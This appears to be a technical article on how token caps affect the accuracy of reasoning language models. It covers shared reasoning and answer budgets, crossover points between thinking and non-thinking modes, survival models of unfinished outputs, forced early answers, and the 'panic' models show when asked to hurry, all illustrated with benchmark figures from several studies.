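After a cut, the program can start again with a higher cap. Suppose it tries caps of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the full output needs 2,001. The three failed attempts generate 3,500 tokens and the fourth generates 2,001. The total is 5,501, about 2.75 times as many as a single run with a sufficient cap. With repeated doubling, the ratio stays below 3 if every attempt needs the same number of tokens to finish. This is lower than the limit of 4 for the doubling schedule of contract algorithms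 because the last attempt stops when the output is complete, even if it hasn't reached the cap. The provider also charges for the prompt each time.

Lowering the reasoning effort leaves more room for visible text, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. Numerical reasoning budgets aren't exact either. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes them as targets, and Google notes that a model may use more or fewer tokens than its budget.

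Continuing from the partial answer avoids paying to generate it again. Anthropic gives sample code that sends back the question and the partial answer, asks Claude to continue where it left off, and joins the pieces. Because the request to continue is new input, the second piece may differ from what an uninterrupted run would have produced. The model may also repeat or skip a few words at the join, which matters little in an essay but can break code. The sample code makes at most three attempts of 4,096 tokens each and returns the text without its stop reason, so a very long answer can still be truncated with nothing to indicate it. If hidden reasoning used up the whole token cap, there is no visible text to continue from.

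Developers can also ask the model to give its conclusion first. To be safe, the conclusion has to include any exception that would change it for some readers, as in the second ibuprofen answer. In non-thinking mode, the model then has to state its conclusion before writing out any working, which may make the conclusion less reliable. In thinking mode, the model does the working first, but it may reach the token cap before it starts the response, leaving the response empty.

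For agents, the strongest remedy is to make related actions all-or-nothing. Databases do this with transactions, which apply either every change in a group or none of them. An agent rebooking a flight could prepare the cancellation and the new booking, and the program would submit them together only after the agent had finished. This requires a system that can hold changes back, and two airlines with separate booking systems may offer no way to commit both changes at once. Where that is impossible, the program can record each completed action and give each request a unique number, so that a restarted agent doesn't repeat an action. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it makes sense to leave them until last.

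## Accuracy when reasoning and answer share one budget

Accuracy falls when a reasoning trace uses up a token cap that it shares with the answer. Nie and colleagues call this loss the coupling tax. In their test on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B solved 56.9% of problems in thinking mode with a cap of 512 tokens and 93.1% in non-thinking mode.

The model does some reasoning even in non-thinking mode. Its outputs average 152 tokens, far more than it takes to state a number, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

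### Where the loss comes from

Let F(b) be the share of outputs that finish within a cap of b tokens, p(b) the accuracy of those outputs, and q(b) the accuracy of the truncated ones. Then

accuracy(b) = F(b) · p(b) + (1 − F(b)) · q(b)

With the 37.4% of outputs that finished at 512 tokens, their accuracy of 99.0%, and an accuracy of 31.8% for the rest, this gives

0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.370 + 0.199 = 0.569

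With a cap of 256 tokens, only 1.4% of thinking-mode responses finished. All of these were correct, as were 16.8% of the unfinished ones, for an overall accuracy of 18.0%. Non-thinking mode scored 87.5% with the same cap.

The formula fits any data, because every output either finishes or doesn't, but it shows where accuracy is lost. Finished outputs were almost always right, so the low overall accuracy comes from the truncated ones. Their 31.8% accuracy includes credit for correct numbers extracted from unfinished text. If all truncated outputs were counted as wrong, overall accuracy would be 37.0%.

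Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, had already separated the share of outputs that finish from the accuracy of those that do. They also measured the number of tokens used and, where a test set includes how much work each question requires, the tokens used per unit of work. This last measure can distinguish a model that writes a lot because the questions require a lot of work from one that is wordy.

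### When thinking starts to pay

The crossover budget is the cap at which thinking mode catches up with non-thinking mode. If N(b) is the accuracy of non-thinking mode, the two are equal when F · p + (1 − F) · q = N. Solving for F gives

F = (N − q) / (p − q)

With the GSM8K values at 512 tokens, F = (0.931 − 0.318) / (0.990 − 0.318) = 0.91, so about 91% of thinking-mode outputs have to finish for thinking mode to match non-thinking mode. If truncated outputs were never right, 94% would have to finish (0.931 / 0.990). At a cap of 2,048 tokens, 92.8% finished and thinking mode scored 93.1%, matching non-thinking mode. Thinking mode used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 for non-thinking mode.

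Nie and colleagues ran the same comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. All results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | First tested cap at which thinking mode caught up | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,048 | 93.1% | about 93% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks together | 2,048 | 86.0% | 75.1% |
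| Boolean expressions | 1,024 | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Date understanding | 1,024 | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Logical deduction | 2,048 | 86.8% | 78.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 2,048 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Causal judgement | Not by 2,048 | | |

Accuracy can rise abruptly as the token budget grows. When the model had to track objects through a series of swaps, thinking mode scored 0.8% at 256 tokens, 58.0% at 512 and 99.2% at 2,048. Non-thinking mode already scored 88.8% at 256.

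Two of the crossovers are uncertain. The 2.4-point lead on MATH-500 amounts to 12 questions. On causal judgement, thinking mode was still 3.7 points behind at 2,048 tokens, or about 7 questions out of 187. Nie and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces for this task are especially long, but reasoning may also not help much on it.

They also say that harder tasks have later crossovers. MATH-500 fits this, but the BIG-Bench Hard tasks don't. Non-thinking mode does worse on them than on GSM8K, yet thinking mode overtakes it between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. This can happen because, in the formula, a harder task lowers N, so fewer traces have to finish. That works against the delay from the longer traces that harder tasks tend to produce. On date understanding, non-thinking mode never got far above 50%, so thinking mode could win with many of its traces still incomplete.

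A developer can estimate the crossover from a small pilot. Because a cap doesn't change the text before it, one run with a high cap shows how many outputs would have finished under any lower cap. In 20 pilots of 50 GSM8K questions each, the predicted accuracies were off by 3.5 points on average. Predicting MATH-500 accuracy at 2,048 tokens from results at 1,024 was off by about 12 points, because the accuracy of truncated outputs rose from 17.8% to 36.5% between the two caps.

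Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, had earlier found a similar pattern with a method called NoThinking. It fills the reasoning trace with a sentence such as "Okay, I have finished thinking", and the model then writes its solution. With no limit on tokens, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on theorem proving with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens, but it did worse on the other datasets. With equal budgets below about 3,000 tokens, it generally did better, except on the programming test LiveCodeBench when the model had only one attempt per question. When a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, NoThinking's lead grew with the number of attempts.

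Ma and colleagues made the model answer when it reached the limit, so missing answers can't be the whole reason that short budgets hurt thinking. NoThinking has a weakness too, because models don't always follow an instruction to skip thinking and may start reasoning again, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

### Do larger models lose more?

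Nie and colleagues report that the loss grows with model size. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, it was 2.1 times as large for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But these models differ in generation as well as size.

| Model | Thinking | Non-thinking | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 93.1% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 questions) | 60.0% | 98.3% | 38.3 |
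| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.5% | 93.2% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 95.5% | 77.1 |

Tripling model size made almost no difference within Qwen3.5. Quadrupling it within Qwen3 added 2.1 points, well within the sampling error for 120 questions. The loss doubled only between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are nearly the same size. The crossover doesn't seem to move with size within Qwen3 either, since Qwen3-32B scored 92.5% in both modes at 2,048 tokens, though on only 40 questions.

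The direct cause is the length of the traces. In thinking mode, the median output was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B. With a 512-token budget, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's outputs finished, compared with only 0.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's. Nie and colleagues prove that larger models lose more accuracy if they write longer traces and are otherwise about equally accurate. The proof is sound, but in their data the longer traces are associated with the newer model generation, not with size.

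The grading differed too. When an output was truncated, the system let the Qwen3.5 models write up to 32 more tokens to state an answer, but for Qwen3-8B it only searched the existing text for one. The extra tokens should have helped the Qwen3.5 models, so they probably don't explain the larger loss, but they make the exact ratio of 2.1 hard to interpret.

A high cap doesn't always remove the loss. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still scored lower on 200 questions in thinking mode (87.5%) than in non-thinking mode (98.0%), with 53 outputs unfinished.

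### Right, wrong or unfinished

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use a statistical model called CRATER that treats hitting the token cap as a third outcome, separate from a right or wrong answer. They had ten language models answer 2,787 competition problems ten times each, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. They turned thinking mode off but asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning and the answer shared one budget.

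One of the problems asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Qwen3-8B produced all three outcomes on it:

- One response narrowed down which primes could divide the number, checked the candidates in turn, and gave 97 after 1,478 tokens.
- Another started the same way but calculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13, when it is 33. It therefore rejected 97, kept searching, and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens.
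- A third tried small primes one at a time and was still working on 43 when it reached 4,096 tokens.

CRATER comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death. When patients can die of different causes, statisticians call those causes competing risks. CRATER measures time in tokens, and its two competing events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one.

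Each event has a hazard, which is the chance that it happens at a given point if the output is still unfinished. Write r(t) and w(t) for the hazards of finishing right and wrong at token t. The probability that an output is still unfinished after b tokens is

U(b) = ∏ₜ (1 − r(t) − w(t)), for t from 1 to b

and the probability that it has finished with a right answer is

R(b) = ∑ₜ U(t − 1) · r(t), for t from 1 to b

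The formula for wrong answers, W(b), has w(t) in place of r(t), and the three probabilities always add up to 1. Jiang and colleagues use a continuous version with integrals.

Suppose a model starts 1,000 outputs, and within the first 1,000 tokens 50% finish with a right answer and 5% with a wrong one, leaving 450 unfinished. If 20% of these finish right and 20% finish wrong in the next 1,000 tokens, the totals are 590 right, 140 wrong and 270 unfinished.

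When an output hits the cap, we don't know how long it would have been or whether its answer would have been right. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. Counting the output as wrong would treat an unknown answer as known, and dropping it would make outputs look shorter than they are. CRATER uses only the fact that the output was unfinished at the cap. When the model is fitted, a right answer at token t contributes the factor U(t − 1) · r(t), and a censored output contributes U(4096).

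The hazards can differ by language model and by position in the output, and they also depend on ten numbers computed from the text of the question. For all ten language models, the hazard of finishing right rose early and then fell. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, the hazard of finishing wrong eventually exceeded it, so an output that was still running was more likely to end wrong than right. The ten numbers capture difficulty only partly, so the hardest questions may be the ones left at the end, and the result doesn't prove that long working causes errors. Right answers keep accumulating after the hazard of finishing right peaks, so the peak isn't the best place to stop.

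The fitted probabilities match the overall results fairly well but are less reliable for particular groups of questions. On unseen questions, right answers to the easiest problems came sooner than predicted at first, and those to the hardest came later. At the full cap, CRATER also predicted too few wrong answers and too many unfinished outputs.

Jiang and colleagues used CRATER to choose a language model and a cap for each question in advance. Compared with always using Gemma4-31B, this cut the cost by 53%, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. A simpler method, which looks up results on similar questions, cut the cost by 44%. The prices were hypothetical and rose with model size. When all models had the same base price, the saving was only 6% to 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the one point the researchers had allowed. Most of the choices also kept the full cap, so the experiment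 provides little evidence about choosing caps.

Another of their tests shows why several short attempts can't replace one long one. CRATER predicts the chance that a single attempt will succeed. If each of ten attempts capped at 512 tokens had that same fixed chance, the average chance of at least one right answer would be 90%. The actual figure was 51%. The chance of success varies more between questions than CRATER predicts, and a model capped at 512 tokens will fail a question that needs 800 tokens of working however often it tries. Correcting for this extra variation lowered the prediction to 52%.

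### Why accuracy among finished outputs misleads

Some evaluations leave out unfinished outputs and report R / (R + W), the accuracy of the finished ones. In the example with 1,000 outputs, this falls from 500 / 550, or 91%, to 590 / 730, or 81%, as the budget doubles. It falls because the group of finished outputs changed, even though the larger budget produced 90 more right answers and lost none.

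The same figure can also make two similar models look very different. On the unseen questions in the data of Jiang and colleagues, each language model gave 13,870 responses:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12,235 | 12,115 |
| Wrong | 285 | 1,625 |
| Unfinished at 4,096 tokens | 1,350 | 130 |
| Right, out of all responses | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Right, out of finished responses | 97.7% | 88.2% |

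With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the two models are almost equally accurate, but Qwen3.5-9B could gain more from a higher cap. Without a cap, its accuracy would be between 88.2%, if none of its unfinished responses would have ended correctly, and 97.9%, if all of them would have. The range for Qwen3-14B is only 87.3% to 88.3%. Qwen3.5-9B would be near the top of its range if its unfinished responses would have been right as often as its finished ones, but the unfinished ones probably include harder questions.

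A token cap lowers accuracy more on harder problems. With a cap of 2,048 tokens in thinking mode, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of MATH-500 problems at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 21.6% at the hardest. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to longer traces on harder problems.

The selection also affects comparisons between the two modes. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, 99.0% of finished outputs in thinking mode were correct, while non-thinking mode scored 93.1%. The first figure covers only questions that the model could finish quickly and the second covers all questions, so the 5.9-point difference does not show how much a completed trace adds. A fair comparison would score both modes on the same questions.

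### Natural stops as a sign of correctness

Nie and colleagues suggest using whether an output finishes within the token limit as a measure of confidence, since this requires no extra computation. With a 512-token limit, finished outputs were right 99.0% of the time, and truncated outputs 31.8% of the time. A system could accept the finished answers and use more computation on the rest.

Part of this 67-point gap may exist because easy questions have short traces, but the scores in non-thinking mode limit how large that part can be. Non-thinking mode solved 93.1% of all the questions. Even if it solved every question on which thinking mode had finished, it must also have solved at least (0.931 − 0.374) / 0.626, or 89%, of the others. By this measure, the two groups differ in difficulty by at most 11 points. Since the model could solve most of the questions on which it was cut off, the truncated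 outputs were mostly wrong because they had no answer yet.

This also means that the signal is partly trivial, since it separates outputs that contain an answer from outputs that mostly don't. A more useful test is whether finished answers are reliable in themselves, and that varies a lot:

- On MATH-500 with a cap of 2,048, only 78.7% of Qwen3-8B's finished outputs were right.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model from another family, scored 63.8% on GSM8K with a cap of 1,024, although only 1.4% of its outputs needed an extra step to produce an answer. Nearly all of them had therefore finished, and more than a third were wrong.

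The usefulness of a natural stop for telling answers apart also depends on the cap. It disappears once the cap is high enough for almost every output to finish. With a very low cap, only the answers to a few easy questions stop naturally.

In non-thinking mode, whether an output finishes before the cap can also separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. With a cap of 256 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 1,171 of 1,319 outputs and got 94.4% of those right, compared with about a third of the other 148. But doubling the cap to 512 let nearly all outputs finish and raised overall accuracy from 87.5% to 93.1%, so many of the 148 questions needed at most 256 more tokens.

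### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

If the trace crowds out the answer, one remedy is to reserve tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues do this with a procedure called IRIS, which needs no training, unlike Elastic Reasoning, a method that trains models to work with such a split. On MATH-500, IRIS works as follows:

1. The model tries the question in non-thinking mode with a cap of 512 tokens. If the output ends naturally, the system accepts it.
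2. Otherwise, the model starts again in thinking mode with up to 4,096 tokens. If it finishes, the system uses that answer.
3. If it doesn't finish, the system gives the unfinished trace to the model in non-thinking mode, with another 256 tokens for the answer.

The first step settled 216 of the 500 problems, and the second settled another 127. For the remaining 157, the answers drawn from unfinished traces were right 51.6% of the time. Interruption experiments measure how the accuracy of such forced answers changes as the trace grows.

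The expected gain from the third step is (1 − F) · (e − q), where e is the accuracy of answers drawn from unfinished traces. The gain shrinks as more traces finish. With 2,048 tokens for reasoning, IRIS scored 67.2%, compared with 55.0% without the third step. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 74.0%, compared with 71.8% without that step.

A stronger version of IRIS allows 512 tokens for the answer and tries again if it can't find a clear result. The table compares both versions with simpler methods, including one that generates five answers in non-thinking mode and takes the most common one.

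| Method on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, cap 4,096 | 68.6% | 684 |
| Thinking, cap 4,096 | 71.0% | 2,567 |
| IRIS | 74.0% | 2,401 |
| Vote among five non-thinking answers, cap 1,024 each | 76.6% | 2,685 |
| Stronger IRIS | 78.8% | 2,645 |
| Vote, or stronger IRIS if fewer than three answers agree | 83.6% | 3,499 |

The stronger version scores 10.2 points higher than plain non-thinking mode but uses almost four times as many tokens. The table leaves out the tokens the model processes when it rereads the unfinished trace in the third step. These average 1,286 per question and bring the total to 3,931. Reading tokens usually takes less compute than generating them.

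With that included, the stronger IRIS processes more tokens than the vote, and its lead of 2.2 points could be due to chance. It solved 51 problems that the vote missed and missed 40 that the vote solved, and because they fail on different problems, the two methods work better together. On the 85 of 500 problems where fewer than three of the five answers agreed, the vote was right 16.5% of the time and the stronger IRIS 57.6%.

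Separate budgets don't help when direct answers are already good. On GSM8K, IRIS scored 91.4% using 204 tokens on average, while non-thinking mode with a 512-token cap scored 93.1% using 152.

Answering after an unfinished trace can be less accurate than answering directly. In another GSM8K test, Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason for up to 256 tokens and then answer in non-thinking mode with another 256. It scored 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it answered directly with a cap of 256. The two stages together averaged 263 tokens, and the trace alone normally takes about 255, so the model seems to have used only about eight tokens to state a result, although it had room to finish the calculation.

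## Answers forced from unfinished reasoning

When a reasoning trace stops early, the user gets no answer unless the system makes the model write one. The procedure for forcing an answer has four steps:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a token limit, a stopping rule ends the trace, or the user interrupts it.
2. The system adds the marker that normally closes the trace. Whatever the model writes next belongs to the answer.
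3. If the answer needs a particular format, the system also writes its first few characters, such as "Final Answer:", an opening box for a math result, or the line that opens a code block.
4. The model continues from there until it produces its end token or uses up a separate allowance for the answer.

The third step affects how much the model can still work out. Suppose it's calculating 17 × 24 and the trace stops at "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 =". If only the closing marker follows, the model can write "68, so the answer is 408". After "Final Answer:", the next token has to begin the result, and the model may give 340 because that's the last number it reached. The cut may also remove later reasoning that would have changed the answer, including reasoning about whether to refuse a harmful request.

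*s1* (January 2025) introduced this method for reasoning models as "budget forcing". According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the system sets a maximum reasoning length by adding the closing marker, and a minimum by suppressing that marker and optionally adding "Wait", which prompts the model to keep reasoning. *s1* also tried stating a token budget in the prompt, but models given a small budget exceeded it. Forcing the trace to close at the limit fixed this.

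### Early answering as a test of reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) forced early answers to test whether a model's written reasoning influenced its answer, rather than to save compute. It cut the step-by-step reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, the answer may already have been determined by that point, with the other eight sentences added as justification.

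*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that a model reasoning step by step often reached its final answer early. When the model instead split a question into subquestions and answered each separately, it needed more of its reasoning to reach its final answer.

The test is still in use. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i of a trace by how much the probability of the answer drops without that step and everything after it:

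sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the whole trace and 0.3 after the first three steps, step 4 scores ln(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero means the first three steps already determine the answer.

When a model's answer settles early, the rest of its reasoning may have no effect on the answer, which is a concern in this research. Early settling can also save money for someone paying by the token, and *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) uses it to decide when to stop. But an answer that settles early can still be wrong, so agreement with the final answer doesn't measure accuracy.

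### How accuracy changes with the cut

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, measured accuracy directly. They let each model finish its trace, then cut the trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. At each cut they forced an answer by adding either the closing marker alone or the closing marker and the start of the answer format. The prompt had warned the model that the user might interrupt.

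The main tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2. Further tests used GPT-OSS-120B, two DeepSeek-R1 models built on Llama, and Nemotron-3-Nano. The tasks were 500 GSM8K problems, MATH-500, recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school competition. The researchers ran each AIME problem 16 times because AIME has few problems.

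Accuracy mostly rose when the models were interrupted later. The exceptions were Magistral on AIME and the programming tasks, where interrupting the model sometimes gave slightly better results than letting it finish. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models behave almost like anytime algorithms. Jazbec and colleagues call this kind of rise in average accuracy marginal monotonicity. The averages don't show how often a model had the right answer at 30% and lost it by 50%.

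A live system can't cut a trace at 30% of its length, because the full length isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore also grouped the AIME results by the absolute length of the traces. For Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral, interruption had almost no effect on the questions with the shortest traces. On those with the longest traces, accuracy was low even without interruption, so it couldn't fall much further. Interruption mainly reduced accuracy on questions with traces of intermediate length, which the models could solve with enough time.

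Other details of the cut mattered less. Waiting for the end of a paragraph before cutting made no significant difference to Qwen3-8B's results on the math tests. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had a clear advantage only on AIME.

Commercial APIs don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning trace, so the closed models are largely untested. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4-Mini and had the model write its working in a labelled part of the answer. In this setup it had the same kinds of problems as the open models, but it was far less capable than in its normal reasoning mode.

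### Reasoning that continues in the answer

A model can continue reasoning in its answer after its reasoning trace is cut short, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On AIME or LiveCodeBench, this sometimes made answers up to ten times as long as usual.

Suppose a full run has a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500. Cutting the trace after 1,000 tokens should reduce the total to 1,500, or 14% of the full run. But if the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, the total is 6,000, or 57%. A graph that plots accuracy against reasoning tokens leaves out the extra 4,500, and a user who asked for an immediate answer has to wait for them.

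Leakage also changes what the accuracy curves mean. On the math tasks, prescribing the answer format usually shortened the responses and lowered accuracy, so part of the accuracy after an early cut comes from reasoning the model did after the cut. The models therefore did not fully behave like anytime algorithms, which have a current solution ready whenever they are interrupted.

On programming tasks, prescribing the format had little effect because the models reasoned in code comments. One task was to find which roads in a network would lengthen the shortest route if closed. The model began a program, then filled it with comments in which it repeatedly proposed a test, found a counterexample and wrote that it was stuck.

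The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one GSM8K question, Caroline is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. Forced to begin with a boxed result, the model wrote 12. It then reasoned step by step and boxed 24, which is right if "times older" means "times as old". A grading program would score this response differently depending on whether it read the first box or the last.

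Leakage depends on the setup. Qwen3-8B seems to have written very little after the cut in the two-stage GSM8K test by Nie and colleagues.

### Panic after a request to hurry

A system can also tell the model to hurry without controlling how it finishes. Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace, written as if by the model, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Accuracy fell only slightly on GSM8K and MATH-500, but by up to 30% on the harder tasks. The models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, which Wu and colleagues call panic.

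The paper defines panic as closing the trace after using less than 1% of the remaining context. A model with 100,000 tokens left could therefore write almost 1,000 more and still count as panicking. The choice of threshold made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B, whose panic rates were nearly the same at 0.5% and 2%. The researchers also labelled 50 outputs by hand and agreed with the rule on 90% of them.

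| GPT-OSS-20B: point in the trace when the request came | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% against 30.7%). Training or prompting a model to reason briefly may not reduce panic either. Chain of Draft, a prompting method that keeps each reasoning step very short, raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME from 3.8% to 13.1% for requests at the 30% point. When the request came at the 90% point, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent tokens discussing it.

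Wu and colleagues attribute over 90% of new errors to panic in a caption, for requests that come at 30%. In the main text, they attribute up to 80% of the performance loss in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 to panic. They don't define either measure exactly. Presumably, a new error is a question that the model got right without the request and wrong with it, and the performance loss is the net fall in accuracy, which also counts answers that changed from wrong to right.

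These two shares can differ. Suppose 20 answers become wrong, 18 of them after panic, and 10 become right, all after panic. Panic then accounts for 90% of the new errors but 80% of the net loss (8 of 10 answers). The figures may also have been mixed up, since the same caption gives "roughly 80%" as the share of errors due to self-doubt (the model not trusting the correction) when the user corrects the problem halfway through.

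If GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs, panic can't have lowered its accuracy there by more than 30.5 percentage points.

In one of the paper's examples, a player picks 4 numbers out of 10 and the lottery draws 4. The task is to find the probability that all four match, given that at least two do. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two numbers. After the request to hurry, it wrote "We have all the elements needed for the final answer" and closed its trace. In its answer, the model recalculated the 115 correctly, but then divided 1/210 by 115/210 and got 1/105 instead of 1/115.

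### Does half a trace help or hurt?

Two studies seem to disagree about how useful an unfinished reasoning trace is. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 and inserted a cue such as "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." With the first 75% of the trace, the model still correctly answered over 90% of the problems it had originally got right. With the first half of the trace, it correctly answered about three quarters of those problems, and with the first quarter, nearly half.

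In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited several models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when reasoning step by step and 53% when told to answer directly. With 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 7% and 47%. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads models.

| | 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 | DeepSeek-V3.2 on AIME |
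|---|---|---|
| Where the cut falls | Halfway through each trace | At half the tokens normally used |
| After the cut | A cue, then a forced answer | No forced answer described |
| What the score counts | Originally right answers that stay right | Right answers to all questions |
| Result | About 75% | 17% |
| Result with no reasoning | Not tested | 53% |

Even the higher figure implies a substantial loss of accuracy. If the full traces give 90% accuracy and the model keeps three quarters of the correct answers, accuracy falls to 67.5%, plus any wrong answers that the cut corrects. Han and colleagues found that cuts did correct some wrong answers, and that earlier cuts corrected a larger share. They take this as a sign that long reasoning can mislead the model. But if the model samples its tokens at random, some answers would change on a second run anyway, so a fair test would also rerun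 the full traces.

Han and colleagues also conclude that later steps contribute little, because the essential information comes early. Without a test of the model on an empty trace, we can't tell how many of the surviving answers needed any trace at all. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a different model, solved 68.6% of MATH-500 in non-thinking mode.

The lower figure may have more to do with missing answers than with misleading reasoning. Su and colleagues describe a token limit but no step that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer. When one limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, a model still reasoning at the limit gives no answer, which is scored as wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0%, 7% and 17% with 10%, 30% and 50% of its usual tokens, as we'd expect if the only right answers came from outputs short enough to finish. To show that the reasoning misled the model, Su and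 colleagues would have to count how many failures contained a wrong answer and how many contained none.

The paper's token caps also differed, because each was a share of what the model normally used under the same instructions. The 50% cap for direct answers, for example, was half the length of a normal direct answer. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual reasoning tokens. Its reasoning may compress well, or the cap may not have covered all of its reasoning; the paper doesn't explain which.

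The sample seems to be small. The paper doesn't state its size, but its appendix indicates that the token tests used AIME, which has 30 problems a year, and the reported rates fit multiples of 1/30. If there were 30 problems, 53% is 16 of them and 17% is 5. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are then 36% to 70% and 7% to 34%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval for the 37-point gap is about 13 to 56 points. Direct answering probably did do better in this test, but how much better is very uncertain, and this comparison was picked out of many because it was striking.

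The protocol can make a large difference to accuracy. In MATH-500 tests by Nie and colleagues, a model with the same 2,048-token reasoning budget scored about 12 points higher when it had a separate allowance for answering from unfinished traces.

But the protocol is only part of the explanation. In the two-stage GSM8K test, Qwen3-8B had separate allowances for reasoning and answering and still did much worse than when it answered directly. A forced answer can therefore be worse than a direct one even when no answer is missing. This is more likely when the model can answer most questions directly and the cut comes early in its reasoning.

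### Letting another model read the trace

A different model can answer from the trace than the one that wrote it. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave unfinished traces to Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI. Jev scores a fixed list of options in a single pass instead of writing text, so it suits multiple-choice questions and costs little to run. The researchers list affiliations with universities and the Mila institute in Quebec, but none with TypeSafe AI.

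They collected traces from seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on five multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and general knowledge. If a model finished within the budget, they kept its own answer. Otherwise, they compared a forced answer with Jev's choice, based on the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace.

| Reasoning budget in tokens | Accuracy with forced answers | Accuracy with Jev |
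|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| 32,000 | 77.2% | 77.1% |

Full runs scored 76.9%. With a separate request for the answer, 500 tokens of reasoning raised average accuracy by 12 points over no reasoning. Some of that gain comes from questions on which the model finished within 500 tokens, so not all of it is due to unfinished reasoning.

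The averages combine tests with very different results. At 1,500 tokens, forced answers scored 94.1% on the medical test MedQA, a point below full runs. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 72.9%, compared with 88.3% for full runs.

On the questions where the trace was unfinished at 1,500 tokens, Jev led by 8.6 points. It still led by 8.0 points when both models read the same last 1,000 tokens, so the shorter excerpt doesn't explain the lead. Much of the lead comes from Jev's ability to answer without any trace. It scored 68.0% from the question alone, higher than forced answers after 500 tokens of reasoning.

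The early part of a trace can also make Jev's answers worse. Given the first 10% of a trace, Jev changed 6.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. With the full trace, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%.

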